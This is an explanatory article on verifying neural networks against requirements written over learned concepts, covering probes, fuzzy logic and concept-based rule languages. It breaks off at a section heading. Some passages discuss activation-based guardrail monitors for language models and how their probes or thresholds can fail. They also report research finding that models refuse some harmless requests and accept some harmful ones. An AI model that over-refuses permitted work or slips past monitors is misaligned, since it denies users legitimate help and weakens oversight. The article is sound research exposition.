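# Writing Safety Requirements over a Model's Learned Concepts

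## Why is it hard to write a safety requirement over pixels or tokens?

A safety requirement for a neural network is a condition that the network must meet on every input in a stated set, including untested inputs. For example, a car's vision system must output "stop sign" whenever a stop sign stands in front of the camera. Engineers who verify conventional software write such conditions in logic and run a program that tries to prove them. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have applied the same method to neural networks, but the condition usually has to be about the numbers that enter and leave the network. The input numbers are pixel values for a camera image, while for a language model they stand for tokens, the words and word fragments into which the model splits text. Very little of what people want from a vision system or a chatbot is about pixel values or tokens. Some researchers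 therefore propose writing requirements over concepts that the network has learned, where a concept is any property people can name, such as "has wheels" or "is a false claim".

### Layers, activations and embeddings

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x and computes a new list f(Ax + b), where A is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets and f is a simple function. f is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, and training adjusts the weights and offsets until the last layer gives useful answers. The numbers that the inner layers compute while processing an input are the network's activations. An embedding of that input is the list of activations at one chosen layer, treated as the coordinates of a point.

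People can seldom tell what a network does from its weights, and image classifiers have millions of them. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two tiny networks, each with two inputs, three inner neurons and one output. In the first, every weight is 1, −1 or 0, and a reader can check by hand that the network returns the larger of its two inputs. The second has the same layout but uses weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for inputs 3 and 2, and 92.79 for inputs 4 and 93. It seems to approximate the maximum, but a reader can't tell from its nine weights how far off it is on other inputs.

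### What a verifier can check

Verification needs a requirement of the form "if the input satisfies A, the output satisfies B". When A and B are conditions on raw inputs and outputs, this is an input-level requirement. A verifier is a program that searches for an input that satisfies A but whose output breaks B. It either proves the requirement by showing that no such input exists or returns one as a counterexample. Often it does neither, because time runs out or its approximations are too coarse. The field's annual competition gives ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for no answer, and a penalty of 150 points for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

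Input-level requirements work well when each input number means something. The usual example is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs describing the state of the aircraft and five outputs that determine the advice (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Condition A is then a range for each of five quantities that an aviation engineer already understands. Similarly, someone who wants a loan decision to ignore gender can require the same output for any two applicants who differ only in the gender column.

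A pixel has no such fixed meaning. The same pixel may be sky in one photograph and part of a sign in the next. The requirement that researchers most often check on images avoids the problem by leaving the content of the image undescribed. It starts from one particular photograph, x*, and reads:

if d(x*, x) ≤ ε, then f(x) = f(x*)

Here f(x) is the class the network assigns to image x, d measures the distance between two images (commonly the largest change in any single pixel value), and ε is a small number. This is the standard robustness condition, which requires that no change smaller than ε to the photograph x* alter its class. If x* shows a stop sign and the network classifies it correctly, a proof of this condition guarantees the right answer for infinitely many slightly altered versions of the photograph.

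The weakness is the requirement's scope, the set of inputs over which it is supposed to hold. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses networks that recognise 43 kinds of German road sign. For each of three networks, its designers picked three test images at random and five values of ε, which makes 45 queries. Proving all 45 would cover only the boxes of images within ε of at most nine photographs. Ladner and colleagues list one of the networks at 96.45% accuracy on German signs, but its accuracy drops to 88.17% on Belgian signs and 81.50% on Chinese signs of the same classes. Those failures lie far outside the boxes.

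Enlarging ε does not help either. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the sign moves ten pixels to the left. Some pixels change from bright red to road grey, a difference of perhaps 150, so the shifted photograph is far from the original by this measure, although any driver would call it the same scene. A box wide enough to contain the shifted photograph would also contain a uniformly grey image, for which the network should not output "stop sign".

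### The missing definition

The requirement a safety engineer has in mind is simpler to state: if the image contains a stop sign, the car brakes. Condition B is easy to write, since braking is one of the outputs. The attempt fails at condition A, the presence of a stop sign. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, observe that this condition would have to capture the position, shape, angle and colour of every possible stop sign in terms of pixels. They add that anyone who could write such a definition could use it as a detector and wouldn't need machine learning. Bollig makes the same remark about telling dogs from cats. Engineers train networks for perception because nobody can write down what the network is supposed to perceive, so the difficulty is built into the task.

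The argument rules out a complete definition but not a partial one, and a benchmark on aircraft taxiing uses a partial definition. A second network, trained as an image generator, draws the view from the aircraft given the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. Verifiers treat the generator and the steering network as a single network with four inputs, and condition A becomes a range on each input. The resulting proof covers only the pictures that the generator can draw, and does not show whether a real camera could produce others.

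Xie and colleagues instead use a neural network as the definition. They train a separate stop-sign detector, g, and require the network under test to brake whenever g classifies an image as containing a stop sign. Both networks consist of arithmetic operations, so a verifier can analyze them together. In their trials on traffic signs, with images shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels and inner layers of at most a dozen neurons, the verifier proved such a requirement for every network. They suspect the low resolution made that possible. On handwritten digits, it found counterexamples in every case except one, where it ran out of time.

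Such a proof shows only that the tested network agrees with g. If g misses a sign half-hidden by a branch, the tested network can miss it too and still meet the requirement. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training g on different data, and preferably with a different design, so that the two networks are less likely to make the same mistakes. This is sensible, but the requirement is still only as good as g, which is itself a learned detector.

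### The same problem in text

Suppose a chatbot must withhold any draft answer that contains a false claim. Tokens are even less useful for writing this requirement than pixels were. Replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" makes "The capital of Australia is Canberra" false, but the sentence can be completely reworded and stay true. Similarity in tokens is therefore a poor guide to truth, and a robustness condition around a known true sentence would wrongly require the system to treat nearby false sentences as true.

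Researchers who verify text classifiers usually work with embeddings instead of tokens. They use a separate language model to turn each sentence into an embedding, then verify a small classifier that takes the embedding as input. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) tried this on two classifiers, one that recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine and one that recognises medical questions. They drew a box around the embedding of each known question, 3,400 in the first set and 989 in the second, and used a verifier to check whether every point in each box gets the right class. Then they generated 144,500 rewordings of the first set and 11,209 of the second, including misspelt ones, and counted how many had embeddings inside any box.

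| Type of question | Half-width of box | Boxes proved | Rewordings inside a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you a machine? | 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Are you a machine? | 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| Medical | 0.005 | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical | 0.05 | 5.00% | 28.49% |

Proofs succeed for nearly all of the small boxes, but few of those boxes contain any rewordings. On the medical set, the boxes with a 97.86% proof rate contained ten rewordings. Boxes ten times as wide contain a fair share of what users might type, but the proofs fail for them.

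Casadio and colleagues improved on this by fitting each box around a question and machine-generated rewordings of it, which gave more proofs than plain boxes of similar volume. But they describe a remaining problem, the embedding gap, in which most points in a box correspond to no sentence and some may correspond to a sentence with the wrong meaning. For example, a language model asked to rephrase a user's question about whether the other party was human produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If the embedding of that sentence falls inside the box, the proof guarantees that the model will wrongly treat it as the original question.

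### Translating plain English into pixel conditions

The most direct recent attempt to keep the requirement at the input level uses other AI models to translate it into a condition on pixels. *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) starts from a sentence such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded" and one photograph of a bird. A language model parses the sentence into an object (the beak) and an operation (occlude). An object detector that accepts free-text descriptions then draws a rectangle around the beak in the photograph, and the user can reject the rectangle if it is wrong. A short program writes the robustness condition, which requires the class to stay the same for every image that differs from the photograph only by masking inside the rectangle. An ordinary verifier then checks whether the classifier meets this condition.

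Across two language models and two datasets, one of bird photographs and one of loan applications, the parser identified the right object and operation in 85 to 100% of cases. Finding the object in the image was harder. The detector's best single setting located it in 55% of the bird photographs, and the stricter settings did so in 23% and 38%. At least one of the four settings succeeded in 83% of cases. Elboher and colleagues take that figure as a sign of what better detection could reach, which seems fair, but it is not the accuracy of a working system, because someone has to look at the rectangles and pick the right one. If nobody checks, a misplaced rectangle can still produce a valid proof about the wrong part of the image.

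The method extends what a user can ask by letting them refer to concepts such as "beak". A beak occupies different pixels in every photograph, so no fixed list of pixel positions could express the concept. The nine supported image operations cover removal, noise, changes in brightness and contrast, rotation and scaling. A user could ask, for example, whether a given photograph of a stop sign keeps its class when the lettering gets darker.

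But the user still has to supply the photograph. The concept only determines which pixels may vary, so the method can't express a requirement whose "if" part uses a concept to cover images nobody has collected, such as "Whenever a stop sign is in view, brake." The generated condition is also weaker than the English sentence. The sentence requires the bird to be classified *correctly*, while the condition requires only that the class not change. The bird classifier in the experiments is right about 75% of the time, so for roughly one photograph in four, a proof would certify that the network keeps giving a wrong answer. The method also doesn't help with the chatbot requirement, because a false claim doesn't occupy a rectangle.

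### Reading the concept from the network

All of these attempts take the concept from outside the tested network, from a labelled photograph, a picture generator or a second detector. But a network that reliably recognises stop signs must already compute something that separates them from other objects, and perhaps also something close to "red" and "octagonal". If those quantities can be found among its activations, a requirement can refer to them directly.

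Researchers usually find them with a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations to detect whether a concept is present. For example, given embeddings of images with and without octagons, a probe learns to score a new image's embedding for "octagonal". A common measure of a probe's quality is AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At an AUC of 0.9, the probe still ranks one such pair in ten in the wrong order. A logical condition also needs a threshold between "present" and "absent", which AUC doesn't provide.

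With probes for both properties, the stop-sign requirement becomes that if the probes detect red and octagonal in the network's activations, the network must output "stop sign". This is a concept-level requirement, a logical condition whose terms include concepts read from activations. Nobody has to define an octagon in pixels, because labelled examples replace the definition. The same approach can be used for text if a probe can detect "is a false claim" in a language model's activations.

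With this change, condition A depends on what the network registers rather than what is on the road. If snow covers the sign and the network doesn't register an octagon, the car can drive past and still satisfy the requirement.

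## What does a requirement over learned concepts say?

The requirement "If the network registers red and octagonal, it must output stop sign" has the structure of an ordinary logical rule. *Red* and *octagonal* are its concept terms, and *stop sign* is its output term, which anyone can check by looking at what the network returns. "If" and "and" are connectives that join the terms into a statement that is true or false of a single image. The requirement also has a scope and a concept map, which don't appear in the sentence. The concept map is the function that gives each concept a numerical strength for each input. If an engineer retrains the octagon probe on different photographs, the concept map changes and the same sentence becomes a different requirement. A network that met the old requirement could then violate the new one, even though its weights haven't changed.

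### Comparing the strength of two concepts

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, set out all of these parts in a small formal language for image classifiers, called Con_spec. It has two basic statements, or predicates. The strength predicate compares two concepts in an image x. For example, "wheels > ears" is true of x when

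rep(wheels)(x) > rep(ears)(x)

where rep is the concept map. The other predicate, predict(x, truck), is true when truck alone has the highest score of all the classes. Users build everything else from these two with "not", "and" and "or". "If P then Q" is shorthand for "not P, or Q", so it is true whenever P is false.

A classifier f satisfies a requirement e, given a concept map rep and a scope B, when e is true of every x in B. B can be every possible array of pixels, some region of that space, or a folder of test images. The formula is the same in all three cases, but the strength of the claim depends on B. If B is a folder of test images, the claim is an ordinary test result. If B is every possible array, the claim also covers random noise, and Mangal and colleagues found that version too strong to be useful.

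Comparing the strengths of two concepts needs no threshold between "present" and "absent", but the strengths must be on a common scale. Mangal and colleagues get a common scale by taking every concept from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The strength of *metallic* in an image is the image's similarity to captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". To analyse a different classifier, they convert its embeddings into CLIP embeddings with a fitted formula.

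One of their examples concerns a classifier with five classes: cat, dog, bird, car and truck.

hasCon(x, metallic) ∧ hasCon(x, wheels) ∧ ¬hasCon(x, ears) → predict(x, truck) ∨ predict(x, car)

The requirement is that if an image has wheels and something metallic but no ears, the classifier must output truck or car. The predicate hasCon ("has concept") is built from strength predicates. An image has a concept if that concept is stronger than every other concept on the list. Taken literally, this definition can't be true of two concepts at once, because metallic would have to be stronger than wheels and wheels stronger than metallic. The "if" part of the requirement would then never be true, so every classifier would satisfy the requirement, including one that calls every truck a bird.

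To avoid this, Mangal and colleagues usually compare a concept only with concepts that are irrelevant to the image. Metallic and wheels then each have to be stronger than ears, which is possible. But someone has to decide which concepts are irrelevant before knowing what is in the image. A fixed list would settle this in advance, but a list that includes ears would be wrong for a photograph of a dog leaning out of a truck window.

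Their other truck example is shorter:

predict(x, truck) → wheels > ears

The requirement is that wheels must register more strongly than ears whenever the classifier outputs truck. Mangal and colleagues describe a classifier that meets this requirement as predicting truck for the "right" reasons, but the test is weak. An image with a strength of 0.12 for wheels and 0.11 for ears passes, even if the classifier chose truck because of the road in the background.

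They expect experts in the task to write such comparisons in practice, but for their own trials they derived them from RIVAL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, labelled by people for 18 attributes. They counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of its training images had it. Trucks have six relevant attributes (wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text) and twelve irrelevant ones, which gives 72 comparisons, out of 522 across all classes. This method captures what is common in a set of photographs, which is not always what an engineer would require. *Text* is relevant to trucks because most of the photographed trucks have lettering, so a classifier that correctly recognises an unmarked truck could break the requirement that text be stronger than tail.

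### From concepts to an output

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, a short position paper, use a simpler form in which concepts always come first:

red ∧ octagonal → stop sign

A full requirement is one or more such lines, all of which must be true. The "if" part of each line joins concept terms with "and", the "then" part joins output terms with "or", and any term can carry a "not". Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that any logical statement about a set of concepts and a set of outputs can be written in this form. They first rewrite the statement as a list of "or" clauses that must all be true, which is always possible. They then move the concept terms of each clause to the "if" side and negate each one, so that "not red, or not octagonal, or stop sign" becomes the line above.

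Suppose an engineer wants the network to output "stop sign" exactly when it registers red and octagonal. In this form the requirement has three lines:

- red ∧ octagonal → stop sign
- ¬red → ¬stop sign
- ¬octagonal → ¬stop sign

The first line makes the two concepts together sufficient for the output, and the others make each of them necessary. An engineer might well keep only some of the lines. At dusk, for example, a real stop sign may not register as red, and the second line would then rule out the correct output. Splitting the requirement also makes it easier to search for violations, since an image that violates one line violates the whole requirement.

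Adding a concept to the "if" part of a requirement makes it weaker. Dankworth and Schwalbe also propose a version with three concepts, in which red, octagonal and the "stop" lettering together imply stop sign. This version doesn't cover a stop sign with worn lettering, so a network that misses such a sign still satisfies the requirement.

The concept terms here are probes trained on the tested network's own layers after the network is finished. Dankworth and Schwalbe prefer them to CLIP because captions are ambiguous and similarity to a caption may not separate things that look alike, such as a circle and an octagon. They also object that Con_spec takes all its concepts from one layer, while simple visual concepts may be clearest in earlier layers and fade later. These points are plausible, but they offer no measurements to support them.

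If the probes detect red and octagonal but the network doesn't output "stop sign", the requirement is violated, but the violation doesn't show whether the output or a probe is wrong. Dankworth and Schwalbe give an example of a probe error, in which the probe still detects red in an altered image where the sign has turned grey.

### When a probe is only 80% confident

A probe usually returns a confidence between 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.5 turns this into a yes or no, but it treats 0.51 and 0.99 the same. Fuzzy logic keeps the difference by letting a statement be true to any degree from 0 to 1. *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022) applies fuzzy logic to rules about what image networks detect.

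In fuzzy logic, "not a" becomes 1 − a. "And" can be any function whose result does not depend on the order or grouping of its inputs, never falls when an input rises, equals one input when the other is 1, and matches ordinary logic when every input is 0 or 1. Two common choices are the product of the two values and the smaller of them. Each has a corresponding "or", and "a implies b" again means "not a, or b".

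Suppose the probes return 0.9 for red and 0.8 for octagonal, and the network gives "stop sign" a confidence of 0.3. With the product:

- red and octagonal: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- a implies b: 1 − a + a × b = 1 − 0.72 + 0.72 × 0.3 = 0.496

With the smaller value:

- red and octagonal: min(0.9, 0.8) = 0.8
- a implies b: max(1 − a, b) = max(0.2, 0.3) = 0.3

The requirement is therefore true to degree 0.496 or 0.3, depending on the version of "and". Łukasiewicz logic, another common version, computes "and" by adding the two values and subtracting 1, with a floor of zero. It gives 0.7 for the "if" part and 0.6 for the requirement. For the same image and network, a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the truth value falls below 0.5 would do so under the first two versions but not the third.

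The choice of "and" matters more as the number of concepts grows. Suppose the "if" part lists ten concepts, each at 0.9, and the network gives the required output a confidence of 0. If "and" takes the smallest value, the requirement is true to degree 0.1, which is a clear violation. With the product, the degree is 0.65. Under Łukasiewicz logic, the "if" part drops to 0, so the requirement is completely true even though the output is completely wrong.

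A second standard definition of "implies", used with the product, is b divided by a, capped at 1. It gives 0.42 in the stop-sign case. Schwalbe and colleagues warn that this version is unstable when both values are small. If a is 0.02 and b is 0.01, the result is 0.5, and swapping them gives 1, although the network has detected almost nothing in either case.

All of this arithmetic depends on a confidence of 0.8 having a definite meaning. Schwalbe and colleagues therefore calibrate the probes, so that a probe is right about 80% of the time when it returns 0.8. They report only slight benefits from calibration and from fuzzy logic, so yes-or-no logic remains a reasonable default.

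Their main example also shows that a requirement can refer to places within an image. It requires heads and limbs to belong to a person. For every pixel that the probes mark as a body part, the detector must mark a nearby pixel as a person. A detector breaks this rule if it misses a pedestrian behind a parked car while its inner layers register an arm. Here "for every" needs a fuzzy version as well. One option is the average over all pixels, but then a missed arm that covers 1% of the image can lower the truth value by at most 0.01.

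### Concepts from outside the network, and concepts without names

Xie and colleagues used a separate stop-sign detector to define a stop sign, and built a general language, NeSAL, around that idea. A NeSAL requirement consists of a list of networks, a condition on their inputs, and a condition on their inputs and outputs together. For the stop sign, the input condition is that both networks receive the same picture.

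NeSAL also lets a requirement use a network to define its scope. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and it usually does this badly for inputs unlike its training data. A requirement can therefore be limited to pictures that the autoencoder reproduces to within a small distance ε. This is meant to exclude random noise without a list of acceptable pictures, but how well it does so depends on the autoencoder.

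Xie and colleagues suggest that researchers and companies could share detectors in public collections, or that regulators and inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply them as reference standards. The detector uses the picture rather than the tested network's activations, so a NeSAL requirement still applies to a snow-covered sign that the tested network fails to register, as long as the detector recognises it. But the detector's output doesn't show what the tested network has registered, so it can't show why that network braked.

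Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, wrote requirements using the tested network's internal states without naming them. In a network with ReLU, each inner neuron is either on (positive) or off for a given input. Their neuron activation pattern for a class lists which neurons must be on and which must be off. To find the pattern for the handwritten digit 1, they run all the training images of that digit through the network and count how often each neuron is on. With δ set to 0.99, neurons that are on for at least 99% of the images must be on, and neurons that are on for at most 1% must be off. The other neurons can be either. The network must then classify every input that follows the pattern as "1".

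Lowering δ puts more neurons on the lists, so fewer images follow the pattern. The test set has 1,135 images of the digit 1.

| δ | Images of 1 that follow the pattern | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

At a δ of 0.99, the pattern covers 84% of the test images of that digit, and a verifier proved the requirement for every possible input that follows the pattern. This proof covers a far wider range of inputs than small boxes around known images would. Geng and colleagues also require that no input follow the patterns of two different digits, a requirement that doesn't involve the model's output. They proved this for every pair of digits at a δ of 0.99, but at 1.00 they could construct inputs that followed both patterns in any pair.

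They suggest that the pattern could serve, to some extent, as a definition of the digit 1 that a machine can check, but nobody can read it. An engineer can object to "red and octagonal implies stop sign" because some countries use other signs, but can't object to a list of neuron numbers in this way. The pattern also exists only once the network does, so nobody can write it beforehand as a requirement for the network.

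### Named concepts in a language model

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, wrote rules of this kind for chatbots. Their vocabulary has 23 named concepts, which they call cognitive elements. These concepts include instructions to the user ("click", "send"), behaviours ("threaten", "masquerade as human"), tasks ("create content") and topics ("taxation"). A classifier reads the model's activations at each generated token and scores all 23 concepts. The rule against tax scams is "threaten and taxation". The rule against phishing, in its readable form, requires the system to refuse if the model is creating content that directs someone to click on something, grant something or give personal information.

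Neither rule has an output term. Each rule only describes a combination of concepts that should not occur, and "refuse" is an instruction to the software around the model. The scope also includes a window of tokens, which in the experiments usually spans the whole conversation. A concept counts as present if the classifier has detected it at any token in that window. Two concepts can therefore trigger a rule together even if they appear twenty messages apart. For example, a chatbot that explains tax deadlines and much later writes a threatening line for a user's crime novel would match the tax-scam rule.

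Readers can check a rule because its concepts have names, and the phishing rule needs checking because its formula doesn't match its readable version. The formula has "provide" where the text has "grant", and it treats personal information as a topic, not as something the user is told to hand over. Under the formula, a model that drafts a website's privacy notice would break the rule. Rozenfeld and colleagues describe a related difficulty in choosing the vocabulary. Very narrow concepts make rules long and awkward, while very broad ones bring back false alarms.

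The five designs therefore ask for trust in different things.

| Design | Whose concepts | What a human must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Con_spec | CLIP's, named by captions | The captions pick out the right concept, and the conversion from the tested network's embeddings preserves it |
| Implication form | The tested network's, named by labelled examples | Each probe detects its concept and not something that usually accompanies it |
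| NeSAL | A separate network's | The separate network doesn't share the tested network's mistakes |
| Activation patterns | The tested network's, without names | Inputs that share a pattern really belong to the class |
| GAVEL | The tested language model's, named by example texts | The classifier works in real conversations, and the formula matches what its author meant |

### Requirements on behaviour and on reasons

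One truck example, "Metallic and wheels but no ears implies truck or car", restricts the output when certain concepts are present, so it is a requirement on behaviour. The other, "Truck implies wheels more than ears", restricts the concepts when the output is truck, so it is loosely a requirement on reasons. It only requires a concept to be present when the network gives an answer, and showing that the concept contributed to the answer takes separate evidence.

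It is easy to lose track of an implication's direction when rewriting a formula. The reasons requirement "stop sign implies octagonal" is logically the same as "not octagonal implies not stop sign", which is the form Dankworth and Schwalbe use. In either form, it catches a network that outputs "stop sign" for a red van. The behaviour requirement "red and octagonal implies stop sign" instead catches a network that detects a red octagon but doesn't output "stop sign". Either requirement is easy to satisfy alone, because a network that outputs "stop sign" for every image meets the behaviour requirement, and one that never outputs it meets the reasons requirement.

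For a language model that should turn down harmful requests, one of each might read:

- Behaviour: if the model registers the request as harmful, it refuses.
- Reasons: if the model refuses, it registers the request as harmful.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models break both requirements. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and compared them with two reference groups, harmful requests that the model had refused and harmless ones that it had accepted. Harmful requests that the model accepted tended to lie closer to the harmful group, which breaks the behaviour requirement. Harmless requests that it refused tended to lie closer to the harmless group, which breaks the reasons requirement. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) later found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in five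 model families.

The result depends on where in the text the concept map reads activations. Chat systems add a few formatting tokens after the user's request, and Zhao and colleagues also compared activations at the last of these. They found that requests grouped there by whether the model would refuse them, regardless of content. An engineer who trained a "harmful" probe at that position could get a probe for refusal instead. The model would then appear to satisfy both requirements almost perfectly, because each would amount to little more than requiring the model to refuse when it is about to refuse.

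The reasons requirement is also too strict as written. A model may properly refuse to guess a stranger's home address or to open a file it can't access, but only the first refusal is plausibly about harm. A usable version would list the other acceptable reasons after an "or", and each would need its own probe.

"Refuses" also needs a definition, because a chatbot outputs free text, whereas an image classifier outputs one of a fixed list of classes. Zhao and colleagues generally counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a standard phrase such as "Sorry". A test that looks only for such phrases would also count a reply that says "Sorry to hear that" and then gives the dangerous instructions. In one experiment, they counted the answer "No" as a refusal. A reader commenting on a LessWrong post of the same title objected that answering "No" to a question is not declining to answer it. The research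 team replied that "refusal" is mainly a functional label, and that what they had measured may be shallower than a true refusal.

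## How is a concept found inside a network?

A requirement that mentions "octagonal" needs a rule for calculating how strongly a network's activations represent that concept. The most common rule is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. To build one, an engineer chooses a layer, collects examples, fits the weights, sets a threshold and checks how reliable the probe's confidence scores are.

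### Choosing a layer and collecting examples

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, built probes for 148 everyday objects, such as dogs and buildings, in the image classifier ResNet50. They used activations from near the end of the network, where information about whole objects tends to collect. For language models, researchers usually try many layers and keep the best. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) averages the activations over all the tokens of a prompt, so that each prompt gives one embedding, whatever its length. It then trains a probe for harmful prompts at every second layer and chooses the layer with the highest AUC on prompts kept out of training.

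A search like this can pick a layer where the network has not yet processed the input. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) describes probes for harmful instructions in models that control robots. When the search could use any layer, it picked the input end of both models, where the AUC was 0.96 to 1.00. For one model, it picked layer 0 in four of five trials. That layer holds the embedding of each separate token before any processing. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), layer 0 was also the best layer for a Llama model, with an AUC of 0.702, so the paper makes no claim about monitoring that model. A probe at layer 0 can only detect which words are present. It may be a good filter, but a requirement built on it tests whether the instruction contains certain words, not whether the model registers harm.

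The score at the chosen layer is also inflated, because the layer was chosen for having the highest score. *PRISM* (2026) warns against treating that score as independent confirmation, so a final test needs examples that were not used to choose the layer.

The number of training examples varies widely. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues train each probe on 50 images that contain the object and 50 that don't, while the guardrail probes for harmful prompts use 2,000 of each kind. With 100 images and far more than 100 activations per image, a linear probe can nearly always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. All 148 image probes classified every training image correctly, but their average accuracy on new images was 81%. The examples without the concept matter as much as those with it. If a probe is meant to detect one kind of road sign, and none of the examples without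 it shows any other kind, the probe can succeed by detecting road signs in general.

### Fitting the weights

For an embedding z, a linear probe computes a score s and a confidence p:

s = v · z + b = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The list of weights v is the concept direction, and b is an offset. A score of 0 gives a confidence p of 0.5. Logistic regression, the usual fitting method, finds the v and b that minimise the average of −log p over examples with the concept plus the average of −log(1 − p) over examples without it. A confident wrong answer therefore adds much more to this sum than a less confident wrong answer.

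Suppose the chosen layer has only two activations and the engineer has six images.

| Activations (z₁, z₂) | Octagon? | 2z₁ − z₂ | 2z₁ + z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | yes | 3 | 5 |
| (3, 3) | yes | 3 | 9 |
| (4, 5) | yes | 3 | 13 |
| (0, 0) | no | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | no | 0 | 4 |
| (2, 4) | no | 0 | 8 |

Logistic regression finds the direction (2, −1). With an offset of −1.5, every octagon scores 1.5 and every other image scores −1.5, giving confidences of 0.82 and 0.18. The weight on z₂ is negative even though octagons have a higher z₂ on average. Within each group, z₂ rises by two whenever z₁ rises by one, perhaps because both depend on the object's size, and subtracting z₂ from 2z₁ cancels this shared variation.

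Training settles the direction of v but not its length. Doubling v and b moves the confidences to 0.95 and 0.05, which lowers the loss, and doubling them again lowers it further. When a probe separates its training examples perfectly, the weights keep growing until training stops or a penalty on large weights (regularisation) holds them back. A new image at (2, 2) gets a confidence of 0.62 from the original weights and 0.99 from weights ten times as large, although both versions rank every image in the same order. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore use only the direction of v. Otherwise, a comparison such as "wheels > ears" would make no sense if the two probes' weights had stopped growing at different points.

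### Thresholds and calibration

The simplest threshold is a confidence of 0.5, which the probes in *PRISM* use. Designers of guardrails more often limit the rate of false alarms. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* runs the finished probe on a separate set of harmless prompts and sets the threshold at the lowest observed score that no more than 1% of them reach. This requires many harmless prompts. The robot study had only 40 to 47 per trial, so a 1% limit allowed no false alarms among them, and the threshold lay just above the score of the highest-scoring harmless instruction. In one trial the threshold was 0.0009, and the probe then flagged six of ten harmless instructions for a task left out of the calibration.

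The effect of a threshold depends on where the concept appears in the requirement. Raising the octagon threshold makes "red and octagonal implies stop sign" easier to satisfy, because the "if" part is true less often, but it makes "stop sign implies octagonal" harder to satisfy. An engineer who uses the same probe in both requirements therefore can't choose a threshold that is cautious in both.

Requirements in fuzzy logic use the confidence itself, so it has to be calibrated. To check calibration, an engineer groups held-out examples by confidence and counts how many in each group have the concept. If only 80% of the images at 0.99 contain octagons, engineers usually correct the scores without changing their ranking, by multiplying them all by one constant and adding another, both fitted on held-out examples.

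Calibration also depends on how common the concept is. Suppose a probe is calibrated on equal numbers of images with and without octagons, and it returns 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1. If only one camera frame in a hundred contains an octagon, the odds become 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%.

### Subtracting the class means

A quicker way to get a direction is to average the embeddings with the concept, average those without it, and subtract the second average from the first. In the example, the two averages are (3, 3) and (1, 2), so the direction is (2, 1). The last column of the table shows the resulting scores. An image without an octagon scores 8 and one with an octagon scores 5, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89, compared with 1 for the fitted probe. The subtraction uses only the averages, so it can't cancel the variation that both groups share.

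In exchange, class means require no fitting, so there are no weights that grow without limit. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to compare all 32 layers of a model because the calculation takes so little compute. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite earlier work that found class-mean directions more robust to noise than fitted ones. The class-mean direction, (2, 1), describes how the activations differ on average when an octagon is present, while the fitted direction, (2, −1), is the combination that best separates the two groups. This difference matters once researchers change activations as well as measure them.

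### Directions from captions

Mangal and colleagues use CLIP to find concept directions without labelled images. They get each direction by averaging CLIP's text embeddings of several captions for the concept. They then measure the strength of the concept in an image as the cosine of the angle between this direction and the image's embedding. This method relies on CLIP having learned the concept, and on its training having aligned the embeddings of images with those of their captions.

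The formula that converts embeddings from the tested classifier, ResNet18, into CLIP embeddings is an affine map:

r(z) = Mz + d

The affine map from ResNet18's embeddings to CLIP's consists of M, a 512 by 512 table of weights, and d, a list of 512 offsets. Mangal and colleagues fit both on the 21,000 training images of RIVAL10, so that the converted ResNet18 embedding of each image is as close as possible to CLIP's embedding of the same image. On test images the map has an R-squared of 0.786, so it reproduces about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings. The rest may be absent from ResNet18 or present in a form that an affine map can't convert, and R-squared doesn't show which.

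CLIP correctly classifies one test photograph as a plane, but ResNet18 classifies it as a ship. CLIP's classifier also labels it a ship when given ResNet18's embedding converted into CLIP's space. Mangal and colleagues take this as evidence that the two spaces don't fully match. For a requirement on ResNet18, though, this result is arguably desirable, since the converted embedding should reflect how ResNet18 represented the image, including its mistakes.

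The concept map was tested by checking how often comparisons such as "wheels > wings" hold on test images of trucks. The comparisons nearly always held, except for those involving text. But a map that only recognised trucks, and gave every truck the same strength for wheels, would do just as well on this test.

### Training the concepts in, or sorting them out afterwards

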